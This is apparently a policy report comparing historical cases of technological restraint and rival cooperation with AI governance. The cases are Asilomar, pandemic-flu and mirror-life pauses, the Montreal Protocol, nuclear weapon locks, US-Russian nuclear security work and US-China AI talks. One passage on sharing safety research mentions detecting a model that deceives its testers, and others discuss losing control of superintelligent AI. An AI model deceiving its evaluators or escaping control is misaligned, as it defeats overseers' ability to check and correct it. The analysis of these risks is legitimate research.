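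Watson complained that the whole exercise had been unnecessary, and called the pause "a silly emotional response", as quoted in Distillations, a history of science magazine. He was right that the feared epidemics never came. But Fredrickson argues that this shouldn't count in judging the conference, because nobody there could have known that at the time. Delaying some experiments by seven months was a small sacrifice for protection against a danger that experts took seriously.

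### Bird flu and mirror bacteria

Biologists have since paused research again. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended the pause to a year while governments worked on rules.

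As in 1974, few laboratories were involved, and they relied on public money. But the pause came after the most controversial experiments, and journals published both teams' results while it was under way. The pause also didn't settle the argument. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous, and kept that restriction until December 2017.

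The warnings about mirror bacteria have come much earlier. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the danger, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. One of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years.

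Restraint requires little sacrifice for now because nobody has a mirror organism to sell. Even so, Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving difficult despite broad agreement that nobody should make one. Mirror-image molecules could lead to useful medicines, so scientists have to decide how far towards a complete cell the research may go, which is another case of threshold uncertainty. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the last steps become easy.

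### The six-month AI pause that didn't happen

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The letter asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules. The institute wanted the pause to be verifiable and include all the key developers, and it asked governments to impose one if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

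No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but he also criticised the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company in July.

The failure helps show which conditions mattered in 1974. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six historical cases that resemble AI. It concludes that private actors are more likely to restrain themselves when the risk is obvious, the field is small, governments seem ready to step in, and gatekeepers and respected scientists support the effort. AI met some of these conditions in 2023. Only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and some of the most respected AI scientists had signed the letter.

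But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed. In 1974 the people who asked for a pause were largely those who would have to stop. The AI companies also had no common funder that could cut them off, and they could profit from a model without publishing how they had trained it. A company that paused risked losing customers and investors to any rival that kept going.

In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar method would work for disputes involving strong economic interests or deep conflicts of values. Cobb goes further and argues that once large financial interests are involved, little can be done to regulate a technology until its harms become overwhelming. The events of 2023 support Berg's doubt about self-restraint, but Cobb's claim is too strong. Governments have phased out profitable products before, including ozone-depleting chemicals, though they needed laws and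 a treaty.

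## The Montreal Protocol: agreement before the science was settled

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed a treaty in Montreal to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Scientists had good reason to think that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, but they hadn't yet proved that CFCs had caused any measured loss. Companies earned billions of dollars from these chemicals, so the signatories stood to give up far more than the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974. Every country has since joined.

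### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to this layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). Each atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

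Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine to react again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage continues long after factories stop making them.

### What scientists knew and what governments agreed

| Date | State of the science | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | Nothing yet |
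| 1978 | Research supports the theory, but nobody has measured a loss | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 1979–1984 | The US National Academy of Sciences lowers its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16% to 2–4% | Talks on a treaty make little progress |
| March 1985 | No measured loss that scientists can attribute to CFCs | Vienna Convention, with no required cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a 40% loss over Antarctica | Talks resume the next year |
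| September 1987 | The cause of the Antarctic loss is still in dispute | Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An expert panel blames CFCs | The US Senate approves the protocol |
| June 1990 | Scientists broadly agree on the cause | Rich countries agree to end CFC use by 2000 |

The United States acted first partly because a ban on aerosols would cost it little. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American shoppers, alarmed by news coverage, had already cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify a ban. American confidence in the evidence later fell too, and in 1982 members of the US delegation said they wouldn't have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

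In March 1985 governments could agree only on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and unspecified "appropriate measures". Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, shifting winds or the solar cycle had caused it.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that the delegates had set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody knew its cause. Sunstein gives the hole more weight because it alarmed the public and changed the politics of the talks. Both could be right. The hole showed that ozone could collapse in a way nobody had foreseen, which made the worst case harder to dismiss, even though it didn't prove that CFCs were to blame. This new uncertainty probably helped the delegates reach agreement.

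Proof followed quickly. In August and September 1987, a NASA aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. On the day the delegates signed in Montreal, its instruments recorded ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, was rising. In March 1988, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The next day, a panel that NASA had set up named CFCs as the main cause of the hole and reported ozone losses around the world.

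### Modest cuts that members could tighten

The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, and the European Community wanted only a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut. The original protocol froze each rich country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then lowered the limit to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). It also froze consumption of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

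The 1998 cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A government that wanted more time had to persuade the others. From 1990, members also had to review the limits at least every four years, after expert panels had reported on the science, the technology and the costs.

After a review, members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. If they couldn't reach consensus, two-thirds of them could decide, provided that they accounted for at least half of consumption. The change then bound every member six months after formal notice, including those that had voted against it. (Adding new chemicals has in practice required amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them.)

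This made it easier for governments that disagreed about the danger to sign the same treaty. Sceptical governments risked only a fairly small cut at first, and worried ones could quickly demand more if the evidence worsened. Large consumers had some protection against being outvoted, and any rich country could leave after four years with a year's notice. The arrangement resembles the conditional treaty that Kolstad's model suggests, except that members would decide how to respond to new evidence only after seeing it.

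Members used the procedure almost immediately. In London in 1990 they dropped the 20% cut planned for 1993, but brought the 50% cut forward from 1998 to 1995 and agreed to reach zero by 2000. The table shows how much CFC consumption they allowed rich countries, as a share of the 1986 level.

| Decision | Allowed in 1994 | Allowed in 1996 | Allowed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
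| London, 1990 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

As amended, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) allows exceptions only for uses that members agree are essential. Scott Barrett, the economist who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, argues that the targets mattered mainly because they forced a change of technology. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he notes that Montreal's cuts were permanent, while the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change set targets for only five years. A chemical company has much more reason to build a factory for substitutes if it expects the old product never to return.

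### Trade bans and the tipping point

Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, a member's CFC exports to non-members counted as its own consumption. The rules exempted any non-member that could show it was meeting the same limits.

Barrett argues that such restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten identical countries are deciding whether to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 3, after counting the benefit it gets from its own cut, and gives each of the other nine a benefit of 1. If all ten give them up, each gains 9 − 3 = 6. But a country that keeps using CFCs while the other nine give them up gains 9, so none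 has a reason to join.

Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders, and that trade with each partner is worth 1. If all nine other countries have joined, a country that stays out saves 3 but loses nine trading partners, so it does better by 6 if it joins. If no others have joined, a country that joins pays 3 and loses all nine partners, so it does better by 12 if it stays out. A country gains by joining only when more than six others have joined. If trade with each partner were worth less than 1/3, a country would never gain by joining.

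Countries still need a way past the tipping point, because nobody wants to join first. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 members accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it, so a country that ratified early didn't risk being cut off with a handful of others. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) cites a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries did lead others to join.

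Threats to restrict trade often lack credibility because carrying them out hurts the country that made them. But the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions also protected members, since without them CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their products back. Barrett reports that the threat worked without members ever having to carry it out. Gorecki (2019) notes that countries making pledges under the Paris Agreement on climate change, by contrast, know that others won't punish them if they fall short.

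Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest caution about copying this trade link. In their model, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely to persist when outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. In their experiment, groups tried linking trade to the public good less often when it required a majority vote than when any single player could do it, but they succeeded more often when they tried and ended up better off overall.

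### Paying poorer countries to join

China attended the Montreal conference and India sent observers, but neither signed. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of the CFCs. The treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years and consume up to 0.3 kilograms per person each year in the meantime. At that limit, China and India, with their populations at the time, could together have used more than half a million tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986.

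The 1987 text promised help with substitutes but set up no fund. In 1990 members created one, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion, according to Barrett. Like the transfer in the two-country game, these payments could win over a government that cared less about the danger. The delay and the payments also made joining less of a burden, and the trade rules penalized countries that stayed out.

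The Soviet Union needed a different concession. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records the Soviet complaint that the trade rules might stop the country from meeting earlier commitments. Another clause let countries count CFC plants that were already under construction and written into national law, which suited the Soviet system of five-year plans. The Soviet Union signed in December.

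### Experts, industry or American self-interest

Peter Haas, a political scientist who helped develop the idea of epistemic communities, credited the agreement largely to atmospheric scientists and the officials who shared their views. Scientists did put the problem on the agenda, but European governments drew different conclusions from the same papers. Britain led the opposition to strict controls even after its own scientists discovered the ozone hole. Expert agreement explains the tightening in 1990 better than it explains the first cuts. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific consensus among the reasons for Montreal's success, but that describes the situation after March 1988 better than the situation before it.

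Industry's interests explain much of the disagreement between governments. Imperial Chemical Industries, a major CFC producer, had great influence on the British government, and CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, had called the ozone theory "purely speculative" in the 1970s, but in 1986 it supported an international freeze. It had made progress on substitutes, and a treaty would create a worldwide market for them. Europeans suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes.

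But American producers supported a freeze, not the deep cuts their government was demanding. Regulation also helped create the interest in substitutes. DuPont had wound down its research on them in the early 1980s, when new controls looked unlikely, and resumed it when controls looked likely again. Sunstein thinks public relations mattered too, because CFCs weren't especially profitable and DuPont had a reputation to protect.

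Sunstein's main explanation is that the treaty was an extraordinary bargain for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made these estimates at the time, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
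| Costs to the United States | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer, including more than five million American deaths by 2165. The EPA's figures depend on disputable choices, such as how much to value lives saved a century later, and the agency favoured regulation. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. Still, the estimated benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, so it would exceed the cost even if the EPA had overstated it fiftyfold.

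Sunstein concludes that ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The table shows how he and Barrett can both be right, though they seem to disagree. The United States gained by acting alone because its own cuts would delay the damage, but it needed other countries to cut too, since its cuts alone would hardly reduce the loss by 2100. A small country's cuts would have made almost no difference to its own ozone, so it had a reason to leave the work to others. The trade rules and payments were aimed at such countries.

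Self-interest explains why the United States pushed so hard, but it doesn't explain everything. The White House's economists produced a favourable study only after the United States had proposed deep cuts, so the study did not prompt the proposal, but it did help it survive opposition inside the administration. Britain's people were also at risk of skin cancer, yet its government put a chemical company's interests first. Good substitutes probably mattered most, because they lowered the cost of the cuts for everyone and gave the strongest opponents something to sell.

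### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

Members had agreed to stop producing CFCs worldwide by 2010 for uses that would release them into the air. In May 2018 scientists at NOAA, an American government agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had slowed by about half since 2012. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* notes that emissions were rising although countries reported almost no production.

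Scientists detected this without entering any factory. They measured how much CFC-11 was in the air, calculated how much the atmosphere should have destroyed, and inferred how much someone must have added. Downwind stations in South Korea and Japan then helped locate the source. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for about 60% of the increase between 2012 and 2017, and the gas probably came from new, illegal production. China inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

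This is an unusually good result for verification. An air sample exposes no trade or military secrets, so the transparency-security trade-off hardly arises, and China couldn't have prevented its neighbours from taking one. But the test was fairly easy, because the culprits appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law, and the government had little reason to protect them. A government that was itself cheating might have denied the findings and carried on.

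The method was also slow and incomplete. The public warning came about six years after emissions began to rise, and scientists never located the source of the rest of the increase. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that old refrigerators and foam still leak CFCs at uncertain rates, which makes it hard to tell how much of the emissions comes from illegal production.

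Another problem is that companies may still make some banned substances as ingredients for other chemicals, provided that they use them up. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses about 12,000 air samples to estimate that the region released 7,600 tonnes a year of one such ingredient, carbon tetrachloride. Measurements like these can reveal a leak but not whether anyone broke the rules. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* reported in September 2026 that, according to research, emissions from such ingredients together with space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

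The ozone layer is nevertheless recovering. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades, but the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### What would have to be true of AI

*Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) recommends the treaty's equity, flexibility and accountability as a model for controlling drug-resistant infections. Negotiators could write all three into an AI treaty, but it would be harder to reproduce the conditions that made them effective.

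The Montreal pattern would carry over to AI only if a leading country gained by holding back even when others didn't. Each tonne of CFCs added to the damage to the ozone layer, so American cuts alone made Americans somewhat safer. If a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one country's restraint would protect it much less, as in the two-country game. The pattern would fit better if most of the danger came from accidents in the country that built the system.

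Companies would also need a safer product that sold nearly as well. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant. Narrow AI systems for medicine or engineering might replace some uses of a general model, but a deliberately weaker system can't give a government the military advantage it wants from the most capable one. The companies giving up the dangerous product would also have to be the ones best placed to build the substitutes, as DuPont was.

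Trade restrictions could give countries that depend on others for advanced chips a strong reason to join an agreement. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could refuse chips to any country that stayed outside it. The same threat is weaker between the two of them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China to compete with it, so offering to relax those controls might be more useful than threatening new ones.

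Finally, the Montreal approach would suit AI only if the world could survive a mistake in the first limits. Montreal's first cuts proved much too small, but ozone loss built up over decades, so negotiators had time to correct them. An AI treaty that started with loose limits and a review four years later might allow a catastrophe before that review. The biologists at Asilomar did the opposite, starting with strict precautions and relaxing them as the evidence came in. That order is safer if the danger could arrive suddenly, but it requires governments to accept the strictest limits before they know much about the danger.

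## Rivals sharing safety knowledge, from nuclear weapon locks to AI

Governments can sometimes reduce a shared danger without limiting their weapons or technology. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that stop soldiers from using nuclear weapons without permission, and in the 1990s American scientists helped Russia guard its warheads. Because each side can keep its weapons, this kind of cooperation needs much less checking than an arms control treaty. But help that makes a rival's technology safer may also make the rival stronger or bolder.

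### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry guarding them. A rogue pilot or a thief might have been able to use one of the bombs. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit locks to the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

These locks, called permissive action links, block a weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code. Senior commanders release the code only with an order to use the weapon, so the troops who hold the weapon can't set it off on their own. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a thief with enough time could try them all. Later locks had longer codes and shut down after several wrong attempts. With ten attempts at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

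The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war that neither government had chosen. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech. Bucknall and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. It could do so because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Soviet Union later had its own coded locks, though it's hard to tell how much American advice contributed to them.

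After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration considered sharing nuclear weapon lock technology with Pakistan but decided against it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The article notes that the United States had helped France and Russia with sensitive nuclear security matters. Some officials feared that Pakistan might learn too much about American weapons, according to the NZ Herald. A legal analysis also counted against sharing, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States gave Pakistan other kinds of security help instead.

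The fear of revealing secrets makes little sense for the basic idea of a lock, which McNaughton had described in public forty years earlier. But modern locks sit deep inside a warhead so that nobody can bypass them, and American engineers would have had to discuss how warheads work to help install one.

### American scientists in Russia's secret cities

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia had thousands of warheads, enough nuclear material for tens of thousands more, and too little money to guard them properly. Thieves stole some of the material, and the United States now had reason to fear Russia's poor security as well as its military strength.

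American and Russian weapons scientists knew each other from the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* reports that in 1990 the Russians invited their American counterparts to the secret cities where they designed weapons, and had proposals for joint research ready when the Americans arrived. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, struggled until December 1991 to get his government's permission to cooperate further. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Nuclear cooperation essential* recounts that two months later the directors of the two countries' main weapons laboratories visited each other's sites.

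American and Russian weapons laboratories started by working together on science, including experiments with extremely strong magnetic fields. Los Alamos and its counterpart in Sarov eventually produced more than 400 joint papers and conference presentations. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) describes how the trust they built led to a January 1993 agreement on protecting nuclear material. American and Russian scientists looked for weaknesses that thieves could exploit, designed equipment and improved security across the Russian nuclear complex. The work later spread to naval and missile bases that stored warheads. The Russian navy admitted American weapons experts on condition that they kept the work secret even from colleagues at home.

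The Americans also learned from the Russians. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding US-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* reports that Russian experts found a fault in American software for tracking nuclear material that could make some of the material disappear from the records.

Hecker (2016), in *Epilogue*, concluded that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex had come true. Nobody had stolen a warhead, there had been no serious accidents, and little material or expertise had leaked out. He also thought neither side had compromised its national security secrets. However, Hecker was assessing a programme he had helped to lead, and nobody knows how much Russia would have lost without it. There is good evidence that the programme reached the most important sites. Roth (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, reports that Americans gained access to nearly all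 of Russia's permanent warhead stores and most of its buildings with weapons-usable material.

The improvements may not have lasted everywhere. Some American equipment fell into disrepair, and Russia still kept nuclear material in hundreds of buildings. Its rules also didn't require analysis that would catch an employee stealing small amounts over a long period.

### Why the work ended in 2014

American officials insisted on visiting sites before, during and after the improvements to make sure nobody misused the money. Russia's security service suspected the visitors of gathering intelligence. Russian officials also disliked being treated as recipients of aid, with too little say in the plans for their own facilities. These complaints mattered more as Russia recovered and depended less on American money. In 2013 Russia refused to renew the original agreement and left its defence ministry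 out of the replacement, which ended the work at warhead stores.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and barred Russian scientists from research in Energy Department laboratories. It wanted to continue the nuclear security work, which it valued more than the science and energy projects. Russia had the opposite priorities, and that December it told American officials that most of the security work was over. That month Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for the security work. Reif (2015), in *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends*, reports that improvements at eight sites were unfinished, though an American official said Russia would pay for the remaining work. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, offered to resume cooperation "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect".

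In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on nuclear energy research and ended another on converting Russian research reactors to fuel that is harder to use in bombs. Russia said the reactor work was largely complete (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*, 2016). These decisions had little practical effect, as Roth points out, but they showed how unwelcome even minor cooperation had become.

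Hecker complained that each government treated the parts of the programme the other wanted as favours, when both needed all of it. Keeping bombs away from terrorists plainly served both countries, but that didn't protect the programme, because either government could still punish the other by cancelling part of it. A basic lock design is more lasting help, because nobody can take it back once the other side understands it.

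American weapons laboratories also ran a smaller exchange with Chinese ones in the 1990s. It collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

### When safety makes racing more attractive

Before sharing safety knowledge with a rival, a government should ask whether doing so would lower the chance of an accident that harms both countries, and whether the knowledge would add to the rival's power or encourage the rival to take more risks.

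Coded locks do well on the first two points because they prevent unauthorised use without making a weapon more powerful. Their effect on risk-taking is less clear. A government that trusts its locks may give more people control of weapons or place them closer to an enemy, and the United States used locks partly so it could leave its bombs with allied forces in Europe. Better guards at Russian sites gave Russia no new weapons, though some critics in Congress argued that American funding let Russia spend more of its own money on its military.

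The two-country game from the start of the report shows how a safety discovery can leave both countries worse off. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and both countries hold back, so each gets 3. Researchers then find a way to cut the chance to 5% and share it with both. Racing is now the better choice for each country, whatever the other does, so both race and each expects 0.5. If the countries had been racing all along, the same discovery would have raised each one's expected payoff from −1 to 0.5.

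Safety knowledge therefore helps most when rivals are already racing, and can do harm when fear is keeping them from racing. The game leaves out the benefits of safe AI, which could be large enough to make a safer race worthwhile. Still, sharing is less risky when combined with a limit both sides can check, such as a pause during which they do matched safety research.

### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

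Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint research on AI safety could hurt a country that takes part. It could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. They examine four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | What rivals might work on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
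| Verification | Ways to prove claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model | A partner learns about chips and data-centre security, or builds in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | Shared safety procedures and a common definition of an AI incident | Governments push for rules that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared research software or computing clusters | A partner uses them to build more capable AI, or tampers with them |
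| Evaluations | Tests of what AI models can do and how safe they are | Tests reveal military secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Researchers can often develop a way to check a claim without making any model more capable, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. They suggest guarding against hidden ways to cheat by developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

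Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to bring out everything a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A test for dangerous abilities also gives anyone who wants those abilities a way to measure progress.

The ranking is the researchers' judgement of the risks, and they didn't try to compare the benefits. Those benefits differ because verification and evaluations address different kinds of uncertainty. A government can use verification to learn what its rival is doing, while both governments might learn from evaluations how dangerous their models are. Cooperating only on the research that is safest to share would therefore leave much of the shared uncertainty unresolved. Rivals could still work together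 on less sensitive parts of evaluation, such as detecting whether a model saw the test questions during training.

### Helping a rival keep control of its AI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a stronger case for sharing. They argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligent AI, so every state has a reason to share methods for controlling it. They compare this to the United States disclosing its coded locks for nuclear weapons. The safety of a race depends on its least careful competitor, but a solution has to be found only once, and they expect other states to adopt it if they can. They also think that sharing would signal that a state wants to avoid a race.

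Their premise is convincing for a disaster that would spread across borders, but it doesn't show that a state should always want its rival to have better control. A government may hesitate to deploy a powerful AI system that it can't trust, and a method that makes the system trustworthy would remove that restraint. Rendall and colleagues also warn that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments complacent.

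Other states might also refuse a solution that slowed their systems down. Some American commanders resisted coded locks because they feared delays in wartime. Sharing a solution would also be a weak signal of trustworthiness, by Kydd's reasoning about trust, because even a hostile government would gain by sharing it if it protected that government from its rival's accidents.

The comparison with locks is least convincing when safety research also improves capability. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. It teaches a model to do what people ask and avoid harmful replies, making it safer and more useful. A coded lock, by contrast, makes a weapon harder to use without permission but no more powerful. Training an AI system to obey its owner could make an unreliable military system dependable enough for an army to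 deploy.

This objection is a reason to choose carefully what to share. For example, a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers would probably help a rival's army less than a method for making the model follow complicated orders. The distinction won't always be clear, because developers can use a good detector to train a better model.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

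Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries deliberately share AI capabilities. They argue that disarmament suits nuclear weapons because countries can spend the savings on something better, but that giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up its benefits for medicine, science and wealth. A model is software, so a country that is ahead can let its rival catch up by handing over a copy. But if the two countries simply promised to swap models, either could keep its best one secret.

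They propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called "OpenSeek". Both governments would fund it heavily enough to make it the best in the world. It would build one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally, since a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies. With no rival to beat, the laboratory could take more time over safety.

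The plan doesn't solve the secrecy problem, because either country could still run a better laboratory in private. Each would need to know where the other's chips and best researchers were. The United States would also have to give up the compute advantage it has restricted chip exports to protect. And a laboratory with both countries' best researchers and most of their chips might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than either country would alone, even if it worked more carefully.

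American and Russian weapons scientists were able to work together for two decades without giving up their countries' secrets. Researchers at a joint AI laboratory, by contrast, would have to share the knowledge their governments were competing over. If the governments then fell out, each would leave with a copy of the latest model and people who knew how to build the next one.

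## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that people should stay in charge of major military operations. None of these agreements limits what either country may build or lets either check what the other is doing.

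### From Bletchley to Beijing

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed problems of human control among the possible causes. They promised to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, but set no limits or deadlines. A government could sign while thinking the danger was tiny, so the declaration showed only that neither the United States nor China was willing to dismiss the danger.

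Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California that their governments would discuss AI. Their delegations met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese companies.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither can check whether the other is complying, but both have little reason to cheat, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Each side would probably have chosen restraint whatever the other did, as Nixon did when he gave up biological weapons. The commitment doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, although a false warning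 could lead a human to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They signed nothing on AI. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) adds that the chips the United States had licensed for sale to China still weren't shipping in September.

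### A dialogue and an incident channel

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Handling AI alongside trade gives negotiators more to exchange, such as tariffs or chips. But a dispute over soybeans could then interrupt safety talks, much as the dispute over Ukraine ended most American nuclear security work in Russia.

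On 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). China's account of the talks was different, with Xi saying the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

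The governments then published nearly identical terms, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and China's State Council "in November".

The White House used the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while the State Council wrote "AI". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. The difference in wording hardly matters for a promise to talk, but it would matter a great deal for an agreement to limit AI, because both sides would have to know which systems the limit covered.

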